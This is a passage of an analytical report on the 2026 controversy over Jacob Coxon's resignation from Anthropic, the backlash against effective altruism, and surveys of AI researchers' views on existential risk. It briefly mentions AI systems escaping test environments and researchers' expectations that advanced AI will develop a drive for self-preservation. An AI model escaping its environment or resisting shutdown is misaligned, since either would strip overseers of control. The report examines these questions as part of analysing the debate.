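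On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He said that their safety work could not withstand the pressure to compete, that researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon did not call the safety work fake.

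Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. The thread had more than 115 million views by the next day and 173 million by 25 September. Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for action, and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence.

Sceptics began explaining Coxon's motives within days, and Coxon gave his own explanation:

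- It was a pitch to investors. Ough (2026), in *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, describes critics who think that OpenAI and Anthropic gain from public alarm, because it excites investors before the companies list their shares and leads to rules that small competitors can't afford. Musk, who owns a competing AI company, wrote that the groundwork for "this psy op" had been laid long before.
- It was a publicity operation for Democrats. Parker Thayer, a researcher to whom Musk was replying, thought the thread was the start of a sophisticated, well-funded effort to help them "regulate AI into oblivion".
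- It was an effective altruist media operation. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, describes a "long-time AGI doomer" who joined the industry and then chose his moment to speak out, with help from the movement's network.
- It was what it appeared to be. Coxon wrote that people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that his thread was "not a marketing stunt". In an interview that Gizmodo quotes, he attributed its reach mainly to timing, after several incidents in which AI systems had escaped from test environments.

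Coxon's finances count against the investor theory. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares in the company would have become his to keep. He told the reporter that he had nothing more to gain from "juicing up" the company's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but his thread attacked that company too. Three days after the thread appeared, Sam Altman cited events in AI safety as the reason for postponing OpenAI's share sale.

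Anthropic could still have benefited from a resignation it did not arrange. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors, a more favourable account than the one in the thread. He also complained that what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" there about OpenAI and China helped people justify pushing ahead. Anthropic did not need an employee to quit and call it irresponsible to advertise how dangerous its technology was, since Amodei could publish a warning himself and did so that month.

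Thayer relied heavily on timing, calling it "fortuitous" that Coxon had come forward so close to the release of a radical AI bill. But a resignation on almost any date that summer would have looked equally well timed to someone who already suspected a plan. Two AI bills reached Congress on 23 July, two days after the Hugging Face disclosure, and the employees' letter followed on 28 July.

### Coxon's earlier ties

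Goertzel's theory has more evidence behind it, because Coxon seems to have had links to effective altruism before he worked on large AI models. In 2021 he was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that has reportedly received money from two effective altruist funds. The Capital Research Center, a conservative group, concludes from tax filings that in 2022 he received $20,159 from a scholarship programme of Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Goertzel himself calls the exact figure "online gossip", because records naming the recipients no longer seem to be public.

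The programme certainly existed. Longterm Wiki's *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future* records that in February 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended about $4.8 million to support early-career people in work or study aimed at improving the long-term future. The entry doesn't name Coxon. He probably received an award, but the public evidence is second-hand.

The scholarship would be much better evidence of Coxon's views than the fellowship. Spending a year at an institution that has had a grant from an effective altruist fund does not make someone an effective altruist, and inferring that it does would be the fallacy of division. But anyone who applied to a programme for improving the long-term future had presumably already thought about it, so Coxon may have been worried about AI before he joined OpenAI.

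If so, Goertzel is right to object to a popular version of the story, in which an ordinary programmer took a fresh look at his work and was horrified. Someone who already feared AI would probably notice frightening things at an AI company more readily than someone who didn't, so Coxon's alarm is weaker evidence of danger than a converted sceptic's would be.

An early worry also makes it more likely that Coxon was sincere, for the same reason that Amodei's 2013 discussion counts in Amodei's favour. Goertzel accepts that Coxon was sincere, writing that his fear "seems heartfelt". He therefore disagrees with Coxon's defenders only about whether Coxon acted on a plan. He notes that 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers organisation, has long advised people to take jobs at leading AI companies and change them from within, and thinks Coxon did this.

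That may be why Coxon joined OpenAI, but it doesn't follow that he was waiting for a chance to denounce it. He spent about three years making its models more capable, then moved to a competitor, and left just before he would have received shares. A person with a long-term plan could have waited two months, received the shares and then spoken out. Goertzel could answer that leaving early was part of the plan, because it made Coxon look more sincere. But if staying for the shares would also have counted as a sign of a plan, then leaving without them isn't evidence of one.

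Goertzel also has a stake in the outcome, since he has spent decades trying to build AGI and would have to slow down if Coxon's side got its way. This is a reason to check his claims about the scholarship. He makes that easier by saying where his information comes from and which part of it is uncertain.

### Who helped with the publicity

Lambert (2026) says in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* that Coxon arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before posting his thread. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert guesses that Coxon also told safety groups his plan in private chats and asked them to share the thread.

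Lambert calls all this "opportunistic media coordination" rather than a mass political campaign. His judgement of Coxon's motives is useful because he disagrees with Coxon about the danger. He thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, and he says many employees of the leading companies are out of touch. Yet he is confident that Coxon was sincere, partly because established researchers who knew Coxon said so. Lambert thinks nobody involved, including Coxon, expected the thread to spread as it did. The Hugging Face incident and AI's new mathematical results had made the public more willing to listen to a warning that people who resigned earlier had also given.

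A more serious allegation came two weeks later. *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public* (SmokingJoe, 2026), a post on the forum Free Republic, reproduced a summary of a story by the publication Pirate Wires. Unnamed sources had told Pirate Wires that DEY., a public relations firm that represents many prominent safety advocates, was booking Coxon's interviews, although Coxon had insisted that he was not working with any outside organisation. One source said that DEY. had also booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, a well-known safety advocate, to coincide with Coxon's announcement.

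If both claims are true, some of Coxon's allies knew about his resignation beforehand, and his denial was misleading unless DEY. started working for him after he made it. A false denial would be a good reason to be more careful with anything else that rests on his word, such as his account of the mood inside Anthropic. It would matter less for claims that others can confirm, and Hubinger confirmed the central one, that people at the company really fear extinction. Hiring a publicist is also normal for someone with a hundred interview requests, and the companies he criticised have large publicity departments.

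Thayer's evidence of coordination was that accounts belonging to "AI doomers" had shared the thread in its first few minutes, when sharing most affects how widely X shows a post. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that these people knew about the thread in advance or that they didn't. If they knew, they would almost certainly have been among the first to share it, say with a probability of 95%. But people who fear AI tend to follow AI researchers and would have been delighted by the thread, so they might well have shared it first anyway, say with a probability of 80%. The reader should then raise the estimate of advance knowledge from 50% to

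0.5 × 0.95 ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 0.54.

The newspaper exclusive and the alleged Soares bookings are much stronger evidence, because neither is likely without some preparation.

Thayer also noted that two major funders of AI safety groups, Moskovitz and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, had invested in Anthropic. This is a real conflict of interest because both men stand to profit from a company whose critics and supporters they fund, although they say they invested to steer it. But their investment makes it less plausible that they arranged a viral attack on Anthropic just before it sold shares.

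*INVESTIGATION* (Wang, 2026), a report in the conservative student newspaper The Stanford Review, extends the theory to the whole summer's events. It alleges that effective altruists made a "premeditated effort" to win support for a slowdown, using the Hugging Face incident, the employees' letter and Coxon's resignation. Two non-profits, Encode and Guidelight AI Standards, had helped organise the letter. Wang links Guidelight to effective altruism through its leaders' past jobs and political donations, and Encode through its funders.

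Some of these connections are close. Page Hedley of Guidelight, who once proposed a coalition of AI labs to OpenAI, has had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015. He spoke at one of the movement's conferences in 2016 and was later a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from the fund of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur later convicted of fraud. The evidence about Guidelight's other leader, Steven Adler, is weaker. It includes a job at the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes technological progress, and a donation to a Democratic super PAC that Anthropic also helps to fund.

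Wang also notes that Anthropic had donated to the sponsors of the two July bills, a Democrat and a Republican, and ranked second among one man's contributors and first among the other's. These donations may have made the sponsors more willing to listen to the company. But OpenAI itself disclosed the Hugging Face incident, and effective altruists could hardly have planned that. Wang's evidence is more consistent with a group that had wanted a slowdown for years and acted quickly when an opportunity arose.

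### The US government joins in

The attack on effective altruism became official in mid-September, when the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" and the White House shared it. Around the same time, Trump wrote that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX". Nolan and Forlini quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accusing the effective altruism movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric" meant to force the military into submission. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, called the movement's ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian".

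These accusations don't fit together well. An ideologue believes what they say, so a committed effective altruist who is frightened of AI can't be knowingly spreading a hoax about it, though the president could mean that sincere people have fallen for someone else's hoax. Neither charge addresses whether AI could escape human control. Hegseth's complaint is more specific because it concerns what the military may do with AI, which people can dispute without settling anyone's motives.

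Nolan and Forlini in turn attribute a motive to the officials. They write that the administration attacks effective altruism to discredit public worry before it leads to legislation, because it fears losing ground to China and fears that a slowdown would hurt a stock market lifted by AI companies. Their account is plausible, and the administration has openly opposed a slowdown. But some officials may also sincerely dislike the movement. Most of its members lean left, and Nolan and Forlini report that some have called for open borders, contrary to the administration's policy.

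Some of the movement's fiercest critics on the left were attacking it at the same time for other reasons. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls it "a dangerous cult" and describes Anthropic as basically an effective altruist organisation, whose stock listing would bring the movement billions of dollars. The administration complains that effective altruists want to restrain AI. Torres supports a moratorium on AI research and objects instead to the movement's values and growing wealth.

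The effective altruism label had become a burden by November, when eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) described accusations of alarmism and cult-like behaviour. According to the article, people regard Amodei as a key figure in the movement's early days, although he now denies any link. He may have drifted away years ago, or he may see no reason to defend a group that the government is attacking, though a critic might take his denial as proof that he is hiding something.

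### Johnston's map of the backlash

Tyler Johnston suspected that the AI industry was behind much of this. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), he used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts promoting the backlash. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", and criticising METR, the non-profit that tests AI models. All nine existed before Coxon's resignation and rose sharply straight after it.

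Johnston found that the most active accounts included those of Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action, Andreessen's investment firm, the White House, and the All-In podcast, which has ties to both the White House and Innovation Council Action. He concluded that people close to the industry had largely produced and spread the claim that AI safety is a paid influence campaign, and that "the accusation fits the accusers" as well as their targets.

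Johnston's claims about the connections are well supported. Andreessen's firm helps fund some of the political groups that were posting, and those groups exist to spread a message. It would be surprising if they never planned their posts together. Johnston also includes facts that weaken his case. Several of the busiest accounts, including those of the commentators Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, had no known industry ties, and a few belonged to people on the left who think fear of AI is industry hype.

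Johnston can't tell from his numbers how much of the backlash these groups caused. He searched for particular phrases and then studied accounts that used them often, so a professional political group was more likely to end up in his collection than someone who complained about "doomers" once. To estimate the industry's share, he would need to take a random sample of that month's posts criticising AI safety and count how many came from accounts linked to the industry.

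The simultaneous rise in all nine lines of attack doesn't prove coordination either. Coxon's thread was widely shared that week, which gave everyone who disliked AI safety the same reason to post. Amodei's essay on slowing down AI came out soon afterwards, and Johnston himself thinks it drew attention to METR. Thayer made the same inference about the other side when he treated quick sharing by connected people as a sign of a plan. Anyone convinced by one of these arguments should also be convinced by the other. Better evidence of coordination would include payments, shared instructions, or the same unusual wording posted by many accounts before it appeared anywhere else.

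The categories also mix attacks on motives with policy argument. One of Johnston's nine lines of attack is the argument that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. That argument attributes no motive to anybody, and many people who have never accused anyone of belonging to a cult would make it. Including it makes the backlash look larger and more hostile than it would if only claims about motives were counted.

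Johnston is a party to the dispute. OpenAI had subpoenaed his organisation, the Midas Project, a year earlier, and the Midas Project runs Model Republic, which published his analysis. This matters little for the list of accounts, which others can check, but it matters more for the choice of keywords and the sorting of posts, which involved his judgement. Someone suspicious of AI safety groups could run the same analysis on the accounts that promoted Coxon's thread and would probably find a similar network of organisations and donors.

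### Whether the attacks worked

The attacks do not seem to have made the public less worried. In late September, Nolan and Forlini cited a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. They also reported that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the officials' campaign began. Johnston cited polling by Blue Rose Research suggesting that AI had gained more importance to the public in one week than in the previous year.

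But the attacks came in the same weeks as Coxon's thread, Amodei's essay and heavy press coverage, and worry might have risen even further without the attacks. The poll question was about AI, whereas much of the campaign was about effective altruism, and people can come to despise the movement and still fear the technology. Surveying people about both before and after they read the attacks could separate the effects.

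Johnston thought the effort was working in many ways, and he pointed to politicians who had taken up its arguments. He and the pollsters could both be right, because a message that fails with the public may still give officials who already oppose regulation a convenient way to explain their position.

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in the November elections. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* concluded that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well. Leading the Future's network had spent about 50% more than Public First's super PACs, so money alone did not determine the outcome.

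The result is weak evidence about attacks on anyone's motives, because the campaign was mostly about other things. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, found candidates of both parties talking about lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. In mid-October Leading the Future's network began running advertisements about data centres through a new arm, Building the Future, which suggests similar worries. Transformer wrote that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though any bill would still need the signature of the president, who had called the fear of AI a hoax.

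## What AI researchers believe and what they think their colleagues believe

Both sides in these campaigns claim AI researchers as supporters. Safety advocates point to the scientists who signed the extinction statement, and their opponents point to scientists who call the danger remote. Surveys mostly suggest a wide range of opinion, and many researchers share the hopes of one camp and the fears of the other. Each side could fairly claim to speak for part of the field if researchers were polarised, with most in one of two groups with very different views and few in between.

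### How far apart researchers are

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has conducted the field's longest-running survey, which covers people who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. The latest round, in 2024, had 1,580 respondents, and the subtitle of *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up their answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The 2023 round was larger, with 2,778 respondents, and critics have examined it closely.

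*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 68% of the researchers surveyed in 2023 thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome that bad. AI Impacts noted that few respondents were confident in either optimism or pessimism.

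One of the questions concerned the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered it, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The two figures are so different because some people gave very high answers. The less worried half of respondents averaged somewhere between 0% and 5%, so the more worried half must have averaged between

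(16.2 − 0.5 × 5) ÷ 0.5 ≈ 27% and 16.2 ÷ 0.5 ≈ 32%.

A campaigner can report the survey accurately by quoting either the median or the mean, but the median makes researchers sound about a third as worried.

A median and a mean can't show whether researchers fall into two separate clusters, but the answers about how fast AI should progress show many people in the middle. According to The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers*, about 35% wanted slower progress, a similar share wanted faster progress, and 27% were content with the current pace. Only 15.6% chose "much faster" and about 5% chose "much slower", so roughly four in five chose neither extreme.

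Bao and colleagues looked for groups directly. They asked 2,352 AI scientists how they saw the technology's risks and benefits, then used a statistical method that sorts people by their pattern of answers. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, summarise the results and the comparison with the public:

| Attitude to AI | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
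| Ambivalent (sees high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The positive and sceptical groups most resemble the two sides of a public debate, and together they make up only 30% of the scientists. The largest group thinks both sides have a point.

People who take part in the debate tend to be more worried than AI researchers in general. In February 2026, 59 leading figures in AI safety gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean of 50.5% before the speakers began, although the question differed slightly from the one AI Impacts had used. Someone who judged AI researchers by the people at such gatherings would greatly overestimate how worried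 researchers are.

Support among AI researchers for slowing AI may have grown since 2023, when 35% wanted slower progress. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. But the 2023 question was about AI in general, and someone could want to slow the most advanced systems while welcoming faster progress in medical imaging.

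Researchers' views also seem to depend on where they work. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities, conducted in the late summer of 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that this automation would lead to explosive progress. A suspicious listener might attribute the difference to motive, since company researchers profit when people believe that AI is about to transform the world. But company researchers also see unreleased systems that academics don't, and 17 of the 25 expected the most capable systems to be increasingly reserved for internal use. Interviews can't separate these explanations.

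### Three per cent or forty per cent

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London got results that look very different from AI Impacts' figures. In the summer of 2024 they invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers to take a survey, and they analysed 4,260 responses. When respondents were asked to name in their own words what worried them most about AI, only 3% named existential risk. 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in a separate survey.

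Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team's short account for a general audience, answers its own question with "Our survey suggests not". That goes too far, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% may still worry most about disinformation, which is already happening. The same person could be among both AI Impacts' 38% to 51% and the 97% who gave O'Donovan and colleagues some other answer.

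The 3% also excludes answers filed under "alignment and control", the subject of much AI safety research. Those made up 4.0%. Some answers belonged to more than one category, so the two together come to at most about 7%, close to the share who named jobs.

| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effects on jobs | 7.1% |
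| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Inequality | 3.8% |
| Existential risk | 3% |

About 16% of researchers named one of the usual subjects of AI ethics (bias, privacy, concentrated power or inequality) as their greatest worry. Most named something that neither camp is best known for, and more named hype than named either bias or extinction.

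Suspicion about motives extends to the people who run these surveys. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discussed the 2023 survey alongside effective altruism's growing concern with AI. O'Donovan and colleagues point out that the organisation behind it focuses on existential risk. Their better objection is that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as forecasters and hides how uncertain they are. But they also have an outlook of their own. They call existential risks "speculative" and present their 3% as a corrective to the AI safety field. Each team got a result that suits its views. Both have published their methods, though, so readers can see that the 2023 survey asked how likely a disaster was, while O'Donovan and colleagues asked for a single greatest worry.

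Low response rates are a more serious problem. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives a rate of 15% for 2023 and describes how the project checked whether respondents were unusual. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6%, but that matches the share of invitees who started the questionnaire. They analysed answers from 4,260 people, 4.3% of those invited.

The London survey team also asked whether AI companies should be free to train their models on any publicly available text or images, which would save the companies a great deal of money. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 25% of researchers in the AI industry favoured this, compared with 20% of the British public, while academics were closer to the public. The difference is consistent with self-interest, but three-quarters of the industry researchers did not support the policy, so a critic who assumed that they favoured whatever benefited their employers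 would usually have been wrong.

### Tools, agents and unfamiliar terms

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey that tried to explain this disagreement, has become a source for the claim that researchers form two camps. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Severin Field emailed 1,090 people with training or experience in machine learning, most of whom had published at a leading conference, and got 111 responses. Respondents rated nine statements about AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) and said how well they knew certain technical terms.

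Field describes two worldviews. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch off any that misbehave, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and they want more caution.

Field's survey found that experts who agreed with one statement were more likely to agree with certain others. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites Field as having identified "two polarized camps" among experts, but the survey doesn't support that, because answers can be correlated without people falling into two groups. Height and weight, for example, are correlated even though people vary continuously in both.

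The published figures suggest that respondents did not split into extremes on Field's nine statements. The standard deviation, which measures how spread out the answers are, ranges from 1.03 to 1.32. It would be 2 if half the respondents had answered 1 and half 5, and about 1.41 if equal numbers had chosen each of the five answers. The respondents could still be mildly divided, since two equal groups answering 2 and 4 would give a standard deviation of 1.

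Most respondents (77%) said that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% said that people overstate those risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. Only 17% thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time.

The sample is small, but it is large enough to support the broad finding that most of these respondents took catastrophic risk seriously. If Field had drawn them at random, the true figure would probably lie between 69% and 85%. But they chose to take part, and people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond. Comparisons between professions are much less reliable, because Field's averages for safety researchers are all exact multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that they come from just seven people.

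Field concludes that scepticism about AI risk may come "more from unfamiliarity with alignment literature than fundamental disagreement". Only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. It refers to the idea that an AI with almost any goal would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Similarly, 58% had at most heard of "scalable oversight", which covers methods of supervising AI systems more capable than people. Respondents who knew these terms were less likely to think that others exaggerate the risk.

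Attributing scepticism to unfamiliarity with safety concepts is kinder than attributing it to greed, and easier to test. But it is also the first explanation naive realists tend to reach for, and the evidence for it is weak. The correlation between knowing "instrumental convergence" and thinking the risk is overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Among people who knew "scalable oversight", 15% thought we can always switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. The difference is large, but the 15% represents only about four people.

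Worry could also come before knowledge of AI safety. People who fear AI have a reason to read about it, and Field recruited most of the safety researchers through an AI safety fellowship, where they would have learned the vocabulary. The most worried respondents also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so sceptics could just as easily conclude that people fear AI because they don't understand how it works.

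Just over half of the respondents expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation, although most of them were unfamiliar with the term for the idea.

Field also ran an experiment in which participants read one of four texts and then rated the statements again. Three were warnings about technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention existential risk. If sceptics simply hadn't come across the arguments, a good warning should have changed some minds. Participants became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. A short extract can't cover all the arguments, and only 87 people reached this stage, so the experiment would have missed a modest effect.

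Field did not ask about income, employers' interests or funding, so the survey can't show whether unfamiliarity explains more than motive does. The correlation is consistent with both, and with honest disagreement among people who know the same research.

### Where the arguments diverge

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the sources of disagreement about AI among guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast between 2018 and early 2026. They used several language models to break each argument into its premises, including unstated ones, and to sort these into five types: definitions, present facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, and values. They then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones on the same subject and had the models identify the premises that contradicted each other. Some contradictions would disappear if the speakers settled a more basic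 one, so the main results count only the basic contradictions, or roots.

One of the pairs matches Yann LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks it will be impossible to control a superintelligence permanently. Both consider human extinction unacceptable, and they agree about what current AI can do. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks many well-behaved AI systems could contain a bad one. Yampolskiy expects AI systems to begin modifying themselves, and argues that there would be no second chance after an existential mistake.

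Among the pairs that disagreed about existential risk, the roots of their disagreements were mostly of these kinds. The right-hand column shows what the shares would be if speakers were equally likely to disagree about every premise they used.

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
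| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Definitions made up the rest. The dispute about jobs was similar, in that forecasts alone accounted for nearly half of the roots and values for about 7%. Values were more prominent in arguments about AI companions, where one guest might accept that a chatbot reduces loneliness and another might deny that this counts as human connection. But that comparison used few arguments, and the difference was not statistically significant.

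According to this analysis, the central question about existential risk is whether AI is an artefact that its makers can design to be safe or something whose behaviour emerges in ways they can't foresee. Field arrives at much the same distinction, between tools and agents, in a different way.

These results count against the accusation that the other side doesn't care who gets hurt. If accelerationists were indifferent to human survival, or safety advocates to the sick people whom new medicines might save, we would expect the two camps to disagree more about what matters. A separate project, in which opposing experts argued with each other for months, also found that they disagreed mainly about forecasts and causal models.

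However, podcast guests are speaking in public, and one who secretly cared only about money would still give a causal argument for moving fast, just as Gilbert and Mulkay's biochemists kept rivalry out of their scientific papers. Koçak and colleagues accept this and make no claim about why the speakers argue as they do. Speakers also leave many of their values unstated, so the models had to infer 42.5% of the value premises and may have supplied more agreeable values than the speakers hold. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but identifying the real disagreement between two arguments is harder than extracting them.

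The guests are also much more divided than the researchers in the surveys. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic, 106 were pessimistic and only 16 were neutral. Interviewers have good reasons to invite people with strong opinions, but a listener who learns about the field from such programmes will hear two opposing sides and very little from the ambivalent scientists who form the largest group in Bao's survey.

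### What researchers expect their colleagues to say

Researchers can misjudge their own field too. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) tested this in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, a survey of specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. They ran the survey in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared.

Respondents read statements on about 30 disputed questions and said whether they agreed. They then guessed what percentage of their colleagues would agree, choosing one of five bands from 0–20% to 80–100%. The main results come from 327 people, about 5% of those who had written at least two papers for the field's leading venues in the previous three years.

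The respondents misjudged each other on a wide range of subjects:

- A large majority rejected the idea that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP. They thought the idea was much more popular than it was.
- They overestimated how useful their colleagues considered benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare systems.
- A large majority wanted the field to learn more from neighbouring subjects such as linguistics and cognitive science, and greatly underestimated how many others wanted the same.
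- They expected colleagues to say that the most influential advances of the next ten years would come from better hardware and more data. The most common answer was better ways of formulating problems and designing tasks.

Respondents' errors leaned in one direction, toward a typical colleague who believed in scaling, trusted benchmarks and saw little value in linguistics. Few respondents fit that description themselves. Michael and colleagues suggest that this happens because researchers learn about their field from people like themselves and from people who are already prominent or controversial. In 2022 the people heard most in AI were often those building ever larger models. A researcher who wrongly believes that everyone else has embraced scaling may avoid a topic they think is important, or write a combative paper against a view that hardly anyone holds.

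The respondents split almost evenly on whether artificial general intelligence should be a significant priority for NLP researchers. A substantial minority thought AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. So fear of disaster was already fairly common among NLP researchers before the open letters of 2023 and the money that followed.

Some of the apparent errors may come from the sample. Respondents were supposed to guess the views of all active NLP researchers, but Michael and colleagues could compare the guesses only with participants' answers. If participants were unrepresentative, an accurate guess about the whole field could be counted as an error. Americans made up 58% of participants but 35% of the members of the field's main professional association, and the organisers recruited partly through Twitter.

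The survey is also dated, because scaled-up models have since done much that its respondents doubted. The closest thing to a repeat covers a single question. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 303 researchers from several fields between November 2024 and January 2025, asking what they meant by "intelligence" and how far they thought their colleagues shared that notion.

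More than 80% of respondents counted the abilities to generalise, adapt and reason as part of intelligence, and the criteria people chose differed little between universities and companies or between fields. Only 29% considered current language models intelligent. The 16% who wanted to build intelligent systems were more likely to say that such systems already existed. People who are impressed by today's models may be more likely to choose that line of work, though a critic could also attribute the difference to wishful thinking.

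Asking people to guess the views of their own community can't show what they think of their opponents. This limit also applies to a 2024 survey of alignment researchers and effective altruists by AE Studio, a software company that also works on AI alignment. To measure misperception between camps, someone would have to ask safety researchers and ethics researchers to guess each other's views, then compare the guesses with each group's actual answers.

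None of these surveys asked one camp about another's motives. The NLP survey's closest item was a statement that private firms have too much influence over the direction of the field, and a person can agree with that while thinking everyone at those firms is sincere. Researchers could easily adapt Waytz and colleagues' questions about love and hatred to ask members of each camp how far money, status, fear and concern for others drive their own side and the other. They could also pay some respondents for accuracy, as in the study of Democrats and Republicans.

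## How separately the camps work and how hostile they are

People's behaviour also provides some evidence of how the camps get on. Researchers have counted who writes papers with whom, checked how often papers in one field discuss the other, and measured how rude people are when they argue about AI on Reddit. The study of papers' contents found very little open hostility, but the Reddit study found a lot.

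### Who writes papers with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) started with 102,329 papers from 12 AI conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard papers that weren't mainly about either subject. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people.

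To classify a paper, they divided its safety matches by its total matches. A paper that scored 1 was pure safety, a paper that scored 0 was pure ethics, and anything in between was mixed. Only 9.5% of the papers were mixed. They scored authors the same way, using all of each person's papers.

Roytburg and Miller then linked people who had written a paper together and found that 83.1% of the links stayed within one group, a measure called homophily. If two groups of similar size chose co-authors at random, about 50% would. For a more careful comparison, they used two null models, which are randomised versions of the network. In one, they kept every link and shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors. In the other, they kept each author's number of links but changed who was at the other end. They ran each model 1,000 times, and the real network was significantly more divided than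 the random ones.

People do tend to write with others from their own field, but the measured strength of that tendency depends heavily on the labels. The safety keywords include "explainability", "jailbreaking" and "testing", so many of the people classed as safety researchers may have no particular interest in extinction. In a trial on hand-labelled papers, the keywords had false-positive rates of 41% for safety and 56% for ethics, which is why Roytburg and Miller added the language model. But they used the model only to decide whether a paper belonged in the study, and still relied on the keywords to assign it to a side.

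Leaving out people with only one paper matters even more. Roytburg and Miller did this because the result would otherwise have depended on how many such people each field had. It removed 78% of the authors. Of the 4,564 who remained, 51% were mixed, meaning that their work matched both lists. About 9% of those removed were mixed, because someone with one paper can be mixed only if that paper matches both lists.

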